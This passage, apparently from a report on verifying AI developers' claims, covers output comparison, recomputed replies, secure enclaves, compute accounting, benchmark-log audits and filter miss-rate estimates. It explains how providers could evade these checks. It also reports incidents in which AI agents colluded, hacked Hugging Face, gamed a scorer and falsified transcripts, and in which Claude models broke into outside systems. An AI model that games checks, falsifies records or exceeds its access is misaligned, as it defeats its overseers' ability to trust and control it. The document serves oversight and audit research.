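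They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies behind the services had disclosed changes that could affect the replies. One of them, Together.ai, had disclosed compression and still passed every test. The paper states that Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai. Perplexity's services failed every test, and their replies varied less than the original model's. Compression or a different randomness setting could explain the reduced variation, but the test cannot distinguish between them.

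Cai and colleagues tested the method against a provider trying to avoid detection. They again used 25 prompts, with replies of up to 50 tokens, and substituted copies compressed to 8 bits per weight. On smaller models, the test detected the swap in fewer than 20% of trials, and often in only about 5%, the rate expected by chance. It did better on larger models, but not when the provider sent only a fifth of the requests to the compressed copy. These results are much worse than the median of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported. This may be partly because that median also covers watermarks and 4-bit compression, which probably change the replies more.

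A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, much as software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests. Testers could make this harder by using several accounts to send new prompts that resemble ordinary traffic.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as Fable 5, so Gao and colleagues suggest comparing its replies with earlier ones from the same service. An overseer could save several hundred replies during the safety test and send the same prompts again every week. The company would have to announce legitimate updates, because they would also raise an alarm. Gao and colleagues mostly used extracts from Wikipedia as prompts, which would probably reveal nothing about a biology filter because they would never trigger it. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) uses test scenarios in which the model has to choose a tool, and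 applies MMD to how often it chooses each one.

### Recomputing logged replies

An overseer with access to the weights can recompute replies from the log on its own hardware. It can't require an exact match, because two runs of the same model on the same prompt often differ.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split very long sums into parts that they add in parallel. The order depends on the type and number of chips, the software, and how many other customers' requests the server is handling at that moment. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of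 two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply then builds on that token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt through the same model 1,000 times with randomness switched off and got 80 different replies.

To stop these differences from building up, the checker feeds the prompt and the logged reply into the model together instead of generating a new reply. It then computes what the model would have predicted at each position, given the logged text up to that point. The model can process all the positions at once, so checking is also faster than writing. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of computers that its makers did not control, reports a speedup of up to 100 times. The project checked those computers' work with a method called TOPLOC, and could save more time by checking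 random batches that the operators could not predict.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the provider saves some of the model's internal numbers with each reply. Every 32 tokens, the software records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, which rounding disturbs least, and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker computes the same values and compares them with the saved ones. Each value has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The reply fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ by too much on average.

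Ong and colleagues set these limits by measuring how far honest runs diverge. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while a hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 and a different model at least 125. The method made no errors in their tests, and saving the values took only 0.26 milliseconds per token. But the tests included some of the measurements used to set the limits, so the error rate on unfamiliar hardware could be higher. The margin for 8-bit compression was small, and according to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's fixed limits fail to detect minor changes of this kind.

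A provider can also pass TOPLOC's check by generating a reply with a cheaper model, then running the right model over the finished text once and saving the values. This works because the values show only that the right model processed the text.

One of the methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, Token-DiFR, closes this loophole by also checking the random choice of each token. Software generates its random numbers from a *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. In a common procedure, the software adds a random number to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. A checker that knows the seed can repeat the draw, and it arrives at the same token as an honest provider more than 98% of the time. Where the tokens differ, the checker calculates how far the served token fell short:

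d = (s_best + T·g_best) − (s_served + T·g_served)

Here s is the checker's own score for a token, g is the random number, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much the randomness affects the choice of token. "Best" is the token the checker would have picked. A small d means the two tokens were nearly tied, so rounding can explain the difference, but it rarely explains a large d. The checker averages d over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on several kinds of hardware.

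After 300 tokens, a batch from a model compressed to 4 bits scored higher than an honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. Compressing only the model's cache, its stored notes on the text so far, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect reliably. With the false-alarm rate held to 1%, the standard version of the test failed to detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, even after 10,000 tokens. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider. A tolerance wide enough to accept many kinds of honest hardware can therefore hide small changes.

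Setting the tolerance also involves judgement. On that model, a widely used software package deviated from the reference about as much as cache compression did, although nobody had tampered with it. Karvonen and colleagues left the package out of their main set of honest runs. An overseer would also have to decide whether to count runs with such software as honest.

In November 2025 the researchers tried the method on five public services offering a Llama model, checking about 500,000 tokens from each. They switched randomness off so that they needed no seed. Groq's replies were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's fitted the 8-bit compression it advertised. The other three deviated more. Two of them used an older format for presenting conversations to the model, which probably explains much of the difference. Testing with randomness off is useful for finding honest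 mistakes, but it would miss a provider that served the proper model only under that setting.

Karvonen and colleagues' methods require the model's weights, which the makers of closed models keep secret. If the developer ran the check itself, the overseer would again have to take the developer's word for the result. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, but it is far too slow. Ong and colleagues calculate that one such system would take about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights, and another 18 days to check the proof.

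### Signed statements from secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an *enclave*, a sealed area with encrypted memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware holds a secret key designed so that nobody can extract it. In *remote attestation*, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with this key, so that someone elsewhere can check which software is running. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to connect a test result to the model that later answers the public:

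1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the test questions.
2. An enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs the software's fingerprint together with the public half of that key. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the published software.
3. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test, and both send their files to the enclave. Neither can see the other's files.
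4. The enclave runs the test and issues a signed statement containing the fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions, along with the score. The statement goes into a public log.
5. To serve the public, a new enclave retrieves that statement and loads the developer's model. If the fingerprint does not match the tested one, the enclave stops.
6. The user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back the reply with a signed statement that links the prompt, the reply, the model and its test score.

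The user can keep the last statement and show it to a regulator if the reply reveals a problem the test missed. The design also detects honest mistakes, such as an engineer loading the wrong version.

Large models may not fit in an enclave, so the design allows the developer to test a compressed copy. An enclave makes the copy and signs a statement that it came from the full model. Schnabl and colleagues consider a test of the copy a valid approximation for the full model, which the developer can then serve. However, the signed statement proves only where the copy came from, not that it behaves like the full model. In their trial, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed one on a graphics chip scored 58.9%, although a difference in how much text each could take in also contributed.

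The prototype was also slow, producing 1.84 tokens a second against 202 on a graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the gap arose because these enclaves run only on general-purpose processors, where the same work cost $2.61 even without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on graphics chips to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. Cai and colleagues give a much lower overhead for secure hardware, with throughput falling about 3% on a busy server and 15% for a single request.

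Everyone involved has to trust the hardware vendor. In the prototype this was Amazon Web Services, which also owned the computers. Researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave, for instance by tampering with memory or sending malicious interrupts to the processor. Because the signed fingerprint identifies the software version, users can reject versions with known flaws. The parties could also run the test on hardware from several vendors, so each user can choose which signature to trust. But the developer would then have to send its weights to every vendor's hardware, and a single broken enclave could leak the weights.

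Attestation covers only what the hardware measures. If the safety filter or the router runs on an ordinary server, the company can change it without affecting the signed statement. Customers whose requests go to machines without enclaves get no statement, so an overseer would also need to know what share of traffic the enclaves handle.

### Checking a large model piece by piece

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a provider to *fine-tune* a model (train it further on the customers' data) and then run it for them. AFTUNE combines recomputation with a secure hardware enclave, so that the customer never sees the weights and the enclave never has to hold the whole model.

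Under AFTUNE, the provider runs the computation on ordinary chips at close to full speed, dividing it into blocks that each cover a few layers of the model and a few training steps. The provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their fingerprints to the client. The client chooses which blocks to check only after receiving the fingerprints. An enclave at the provider loads each chosen block, confirms that the saved numbers match the fingerprints, repeats the calculation and reports whether the results agree within a tolerance. Neighbouring blocks share the numbers at their boundary, so the provider can't alter one block without creating a mismatch somewhere. To check a reply from the finished model, the enclave repeats the calculation for some of the layers that produced it.

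Fine-tuning took 11% to 36% longer on two language models with 8 and 14 billion weights. The provider had to store 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. An enclave needed 21 seconds to two minutes to check a block. If the provider had tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random would detect the tampering about 65% of the time.

When AFTUNE checks replies, its tolerance for rounding errors is a weak point. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, these errors were so large that an attacker could hide changes among them. Using 32-bit numbers made the errors thousands of times smaller, but these numbers take up twice the memory. Jin and colleagues also assume that nobody breaks into the enclave.

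### How the methods compare

| Method | What the overseer needs | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs | An ordinary account and trusted replies for comparison | Under $1 per audit for Gao and colleagues | Mild compression; occasional substitution; special treatment of test prompts; changes that the prompts do not trigger |
| Recomputing replies | The weights, settings and logged replies, and usually the seed or saved internal values | One run of the model over each sampled reply, at most a few dollars per million tokens | Changes within the tolerance; replies missing from the log; with TOPLOC, text written by a cheaper model |
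| Remote attestation | Enclaves at the provider and trust in the hardware vendor | From about 3% of throughput for Cai and colleagues to 48 times the price of a graphics chip for Schnabl and colleagues | Broken enclaves; traffic served elsewhere; filters and routers outside the enclave |

For a closed model, output comparison is the only one of these checks that an overseer can start without the company's help, and the overseer needs saved replies from around the time of the safety test to do it. If the comparison shows a mismatch, the overseer can first ask for the dated history of settings, since an announced update or a new system prompt may explain the change. If the history doesn't explain it, the overseer has a much stronger case for demanding access to the weights or a check inside an enclave.

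## Checking claims about training, computing power and test results

Companies also make claims about the past: how much computing power went into a model, what data it learned from, how it scored before release, and whether they trained anything else. An overseer can check these claims only against surviving records from that time.

The most detailed breakdown of the problem comes from work on treaties, where the party under inspection may be a state determined to cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that this party declares which data centres it owns and what it used them for. The inspector then has to verify four things:

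- **Declared uses are accurate.** The developer really produced this model from this data with this code.
- **Declared uses comply with the rules.** For example, the model passed the required safety tests.
- **Known data centres did no large undeclared work.**
- **There are no large undeclared data centres.**

"Large" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Anyone trying to cheat will choose whichever of the four the inspector checks least well, so three excellent checks help little if the fourth is poor.

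The records of one training run cannot settle claims that there is no undeclared work and that there are no undeclared data centres. The overseer has to account for every chip over the whole period. This is possible in principle in a known data centre, because the chips can do only a limited amount of work and the declared uses should add up to roughly that amount. For hidden data centres, the overseer has no known total to check against unless somebody has tracked the chips since they left the factory. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and also relying on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

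In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. A national regulator checking one company has an easier task than a treaty inspector, because chip sellers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers in the same country also keep records.

### Compute accounting

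In *compute accounting*, the overseer estimates how much work a set of chips did and checks whether the declared uses explain nearly all of it. The unit is the operation, a single addition or multiplication:

total operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. As an illustration, suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation:

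10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The company declares one training run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token of training text, so a model with 200 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That leaves about 0.7 × 10^25 operations, or 23% of the total, unexplained. The EU AI Act sets its threshold for models with systemic risk at 10^25 operations, so the unexplained computing could include an undeclared training run more than two-thirds of that size.

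| Number | Records that supply it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Inventory with serial numbers; sellers' invoices; cloud contracts | The company can leave chips off its own inventory |
| Time in use | Scheduler logs, which list the jobs that ran on each chip; cloud bills; power meters | The company writes the scheduler log; bills and meters do not reveal the purpose of the work |
| Peak speed | Manufacturer's specifications; tests on a reference chip | It depends on the number format the job used |
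| Utilisation | Chip telemetry; training speed in the run logs; power readings | It varies widely between jobs |
| Declared operations | Model design, token counts and training code | The declaration may be false |

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), describes two ways to estimate the computing power used in a training run, one from the hardware and one from the model's design. The Commission's guidelines let developers use either, according to *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. An overseer would learn more by asking for both, since the two estimates draw on different records and should roughly agree.

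Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. Baker and colleagues put it anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. In the example, the gap disappears if the true figure is 31% and grows to 38% of the total if it is 50%. An honest company with inefficient software can therefore look the same as an efficient one that is hiding a training run. Baker and colleagues would assume a high but achievable utilisation, so that no company can hide work by running more efficiently than expected. They would offer technical help to honest companies that fall short of it.

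A gap can have other innocent causes. The chips may have served customers, run small experiments or simulations, or stood idle. Hardware faults may have forced the company to repeat part of the run. Training software often recalculates intermediate results to save memory, so an estimate based on power readings will include operations that the rule of thumb leaves out. The overseer can ask the company to match the missing 23% to particular jobs in the scheduler log, then check those explanations against other records. If the company attributes half the gap to serving customers, its invoices should show a matching amount of business.

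A dishonest company can also close the gap by overstating the work it declares. Baker and colleagues describe how it could claim to have run the same job several times, or submit code padded with calculations that the chips never performed. The total is therefore only as reliable as the checks on each declared run.

### Measuring the chips from outside

Power readings can also help identify the type of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to readings from the declared work (answering prompts and standing idle), and the model raised an alarm when readings differed. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

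This approach needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson cites two earlier studies whose classifiers learned from such examples and identified training with 97% to 98% accuracy, but in one, detection fell to 43% for an unfamiliar disguise. The weak point of Kimpson's method is the recording of declared work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. The experiment also used a very small model on a single chip and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector.

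Devices that record the traffic between machines could supply more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting this traffic as evidence of what the chips did, but does not cover hidden data centres. Storing all the traffic would be impractical. Baker and colleagues calculate that each device would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to record random samples or process the data as it arrives.

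### Re-running parts of a training run

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing power as the original, but a verifier can repeat a small part. In each training step, the software takes a batch of data, measures the model's errors and adjusts the weights slightly. Developers regularly save the weights as *checkpoints* so that they can resume after a crash. A verifier who has two neighbouring checkpoints, together with the data, code and settings used between them, can train from the earlier one and check whether the result matches the later one. As with recomputed replies, the verifier has to allow for small differences because different chips round numbers differently.

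Jia and colleagues developed this idea into *proof-of-learning* in 2021. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it, the developer periodically logs the weights and the data it used, and the verifier replays segments of the run. However, a dishonest developer can join segments from different training runs and present them as a single run. Every segment will replay correctly except where two runs meet. If there is one join among 1,000 segments, a verifier who replays 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Developers can also choose the starting weights, invent data or arrange its order to make a run that never happened look genuine.

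*Proof-of-training-data*, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023, addresses several of these attacks. The starting weights and the order of the data must be verifiably random, so the developer cannot arrange them to produce a chosen result. The verifier also runs tests that need little computation on every segment, looking for abrupt jumps in the weights and checking that each checkpoint has partly memorised the most recent training data. Baker and colleagues caution that these defences have had only limited testing. A random data order also does not suit training in which the model generates new data as it learns. And a dishonest developer could submit training code that only loads finished weights hidden in the data, so the verifier has to examine the code as well.

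Later designs make the records harder to change. In *OVIG* (2026), everyone knows the order of the data before training starts. The provider publishes the root of a Merkle tree covering its checkpoints before it learns which intervals the auditors will replay, so it cannot repair the relevant checkpoints afterwards. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), the training platform, not the developer, writes and signs the record, though the prototype handles only fairly simple models for tables and images. AFTUNE checks fine-tuning block by block inside an enclave. None of these designs is ready for routine use on the largest models, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates proof-of-learning and related methods as still requiring research and development.

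### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replaying a segment requires access to the weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof could let the developer keep both secret. The developer would first commit to them by publishing a fingerprint of each, then prove that the training calculation turns one committed set of weights into the next.

These proofs are slow because they have to cover every intermediate value in the calculation. They also use whole-number arithmetic, often with 256-bit numbers, while AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report proof times for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Proving one step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000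 steps would take one chip two to four weeks. A newer system in their review needs 17 to 31 seconds a step, using two to four chips.

Training a leading model from scratch is a much larger job. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an earlier estimate that proving it would multiply the cost by about 500,000. Their own design avoids this by proving only samples:

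1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, its software publishes fingerprints of selected intermediate results. Devices on the network separately fingerprint the traffic between machines, so the developer can't invent the whole record.
3. The auditor picks a step and some of its results. The developer repeats the calculation and proves that these results follow from the committed inputs.

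If 1% of the entries in a result were wrong, checking 4,605 entries at random would almost certainly reveal an error. The developer could also prove after each step that the training run had stayed below a declared total of operations, which would give regulators more than the company's word that it had not crossed a legal threshold.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result every time. Nobody has built the system. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving, at a useful scale, the part of each training step that calculates how to adjust the weights, and failure there could force a redesign. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement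 learning, models that use only some of their weights for each token, or training spread across several data centres. An overseer therefore cannot count on this method for current models.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, take on the easier task of proving how well the finished model scores. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer cannot train the model on that text. The developer then proves the score without revealing the weights. For a text of 512 tokens, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations measured in the prototype. Checking the proof took less than half a second. The length of the training run does not affect how long this takes, because the proof does not cover training. The proof could therefore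 support a claim about a test score but not one about which data the developer used.

### Auditing test results

Many important scores now come from tests of agents, in which a program grades the outcome of each task. The logs should contain a *transcript* of each attempt, with the instructions, the model's actions and replies, and the grade. An overseer can recalculate the score from these transcripts.

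*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) did this for HAL, a public ranking of AI agents that also publishes its logs. In one test, agents change flight bookings for a simulated airline customer. HAL's general-purpose agent scored 13 percentage points below an agent built for the test, which suggested that a general design is much less accurate. But the grading program ran only when a conversation ended in one of the ways it recognised. The general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and stopped, so the program graded just 51% of its attempts and recorded the others as failures. It graded 98% of the specialised agent's attempts.

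Liu replayed the logged actions from the ungraded attempts and graded them by the test's rules. The general-purpose agent's score rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the two agents tied. Most of the gain came from tasks that only required looking something up, which the rules count as passed if the agent leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change to a booking, the score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, but all 23 newly passed attempts contained the necessary change. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks. They marked the published scores as a lower bound but did not replace them.

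The logs also had to be read with care, because HAL had stored the grading program's actions among the agent's in 68% of the 2,334 airline records. Of these records, 58 showed the complete correct solution even though the agent had used no tools. Regrading can introduce errors too. On another benchmark, a newer version of the grading software misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting a fault. An overseer should therefore record which version of the grader produced each score.

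Recalculating a score does not show whether the model passed the tests legitimately, so someone has to read the transcripts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of scores that were too high because agents found the answers online or altered the grading code, and of scores that were too low because tools were missing or the grader was too strict. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper that introduced HAL, reports that log analysis found real test questions among the examples given to one agent. The researchers withdrew that agent's results.

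A single task can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, so overseers increasingly use AI models to search the transcripts. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave models a list of known ways to cheat on each test and had them search its old logs. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used AI scanners to find real flaws in five widely used tests. The scanners found some flaws that human readers would probably have missed, but overlooked others. The researchers calculate that to rule out a flaw affecting 5% of transcripts, a person would have to read about 75 transcripts without finding it, while a scanner that catches only half the flaws would have to check about 120. Britain's AI Security Institute treats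 its own counts of cheating as minimums because its searches can also miss cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

The overseer can also re-run some of the tasks, using the same model version, tools, time limits and grader. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the overseer has to compare overall pass rates. If a company reports 70% and the overseer re-runs 50 tasks, a pass rate from about 57% to 83% would be consistent with the claim, so a re-run of that size would reveal only a large exaggeration.

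None of this helps if the company ran a test ten times and handed over only the logs of the best run. If a model has a 60% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, its best score in ten runs will average more than 67%, and every entry in that run's log will be genuine. Compute accounting is too coarse to detect the other nine runs. For the model with 200 billion weights in the earlier example, even a run of 100 tasks at a billion tokens each would use about 0.1% of the chips' total work over the 90 days.

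The overseer has to look for the missing runs in the scheduler log, the test platform's list of jobs and, where an outside firm did the testing, that firm's bills. Companies also discard runs for good reasons, such as a crash or a wrong setting. It helps if they register each run before it starts and state then what would justify discarding it, because a low score can easily look like a technical fault afterwards.

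## Checking safeguards and incident reports against operating logs

An AI service adds to its records every time somebody uses it. For a chat request, the operator's software can store the time, the account, the model version, the user's message, the model's reply and the number of tokens billed. If a safety filter checks the request, another entry records the filter's score and decision. Separate entries cover account enforcement, including warnings, suspensions and appeals.

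An agent leaves a much longer record, a transcript containing the task, the reasoning the model writes out before acting (its *chain of thought*), and each *tool call* (an instruction to other software) with its result. An overseer can use the filter's entries to estimate how much harmful traffic gets through, and the transcripts to reconstruct what an agent did.

### Estimating what a filter misses

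Suppose a company reports that its filter blocked 20,000 requests last month. That number would rise if the filter got better, if more people tried to misuse the model, or if the filter blocked more harmless requests by mistake. To work out what share of harmful requests the filter missed, the overseer has to find the harmful ones among those the filter let through. A random sample of what customers actually sent past the filter can reveal attacks that the overseer didn't think to include in prepared test requests, like those suggested earlier for Fable 5.

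If *C* is the number of harmful requests the filter caught and *M* the number it missed, then:

miss rate = M / (M + C)

Experts estimate *C* by labelling a sample of the blocked requests. To estimate *M*, they label *n* of the *N* requests that passed and count the *k* harmful ones, which gives M ≈ N × k / n.

For example, a service might receive 10 million requests a month. The filter blocks 20,000, and the experts judge a quarter of these harmful, so *C* is about 5,000. They then label 10,000 of the 9.98 million requests that passed and find one harmful request. This gives an estimate of about 998 missed requests and a miss rate of 17%. Because the estimate rests on a single case, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 25 to about 5,600 missed requests, or a miss rate of 0.5% to 53%. Even if the experts had found none, the filter could still have missed about 3,000 harmful requests,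 or 37%.

Labelling mistakes can distort the estimate more than random sampling error. If the experts wrongly label one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful, the sample will contain about ten false cases, which scale up to nearly 10,000 misses that never happened. A second person therefore has to check every request that the first expert labels harmful.

The filter's own scores can make the labelling more efficient. Suppose 100,000 of the requests that passed had scored just below the threshold. The experts label 5,000 of these and find 40 harmful ones, which implies about 800 misses, with a range of 570 to 1,090. They label another 5,000 from the remaining 9.88 million and find none, but that group could still contain up to 5,900 harmful requests. The overseer would also expect it to include any harmful requests that scored well below the threshold, for example because somebody had disguised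 them as routine laboratory work.

A second detector that works differently can help estimate how many harmful requests a filter missed. Suppose it scans all the traffic and finds 3,000 requests that experts confirm as harmful, of which the filter had blocked 2,400. This suggests that the filter catches about 80% of harmful requests, so if it blocked 5,000 in total, it missed about 1,250. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The calculation assumes that the two detectors fail independently. If both are language models trained on similar examples, they will probably miss many of the same disguised requests, and the true number of misses will be higher than the estimate.

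These estimates cover only the traffic the operator put into the pool, so the overseer should first check the pool's size against the number of requests billed.

### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit known software flaws. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, looked for ways to cheat together, and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

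OpenAI then invited two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators received a copy of 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chains of thought, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no access to the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

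How OpenAI selected the transcripts affected what the investigators could learn from them. The first batch of about 285 came from a search for signs of intrusion, so it would overrepresent agents that took part in the attack. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this data, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a simple search for agents that had used the main board. An overseer who receives a selection of records should always ask for the search rule that produced it.

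Wijk and colleagues traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Their chains of thought showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, while stealing answers seems to have been a lesser motive.

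To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but parts of many transcripts were missing, so the records covered only a little over 90% of it. The same method works on any log if there is a second record to sample from. Even if all 100 messages had matched, about 3% of the activity could still have been missing.

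Some of the transcripts were also falsified, by the agents rather than the operator. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and they found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such entries. All the cases that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. But the AI classifier they used to search for them missed several, including some by the agent that had founded the board, so it might have missed more skilful falsification altogether.

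The message board was probably intact, but the investigators could not be certain because agents had gained administrator rights over the system hosting it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. Regular copies held elsewhere would have reduced this doubt.

The investigators had six days to analyze more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The choice was uncomfortable because the same model had taken part in the attack. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a plainly deceptive action without making the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues found no sign of deliberate lying but were not confident that they would have noticed it.

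OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Commenters on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to these limits and to OpenAI's right to redact the report. The month before, METR had proposed that companies log all such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

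OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails in the company's commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe, but this important claim still lacks an outside check. An overseer could test it by running those guardrails over the saved transcripts in chronological order and noting when the first alarm went off. This replay would not show how the agents would have responded to being blocked.

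### Searching old transcripts for unnoticed incidents

The METR investigators knew which week to look at, but a company checking whether its own models have done something similar has to search records in which nobody has yet noticed a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how such a search can go wrong. In July, the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models might have had internet access. The agents found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the real internet.

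In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found that its own search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

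Finding the four known incidents again is only modest evidence that the search works. A search that detects half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The four may also have been unusually alike, because the same outside partner built all four tests. As with OpenAI's monitor, staged incidents would be a better test, especially if they varied. They would have to be added before the first stage, because Claude never reviewed the 472 million transcripts that stage filtered out.

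On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases, which the company considers much less severe. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In others, it got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, or evaded limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and reported that the cases identified so far had minimal impact. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so mostly only they can check its account against their records.

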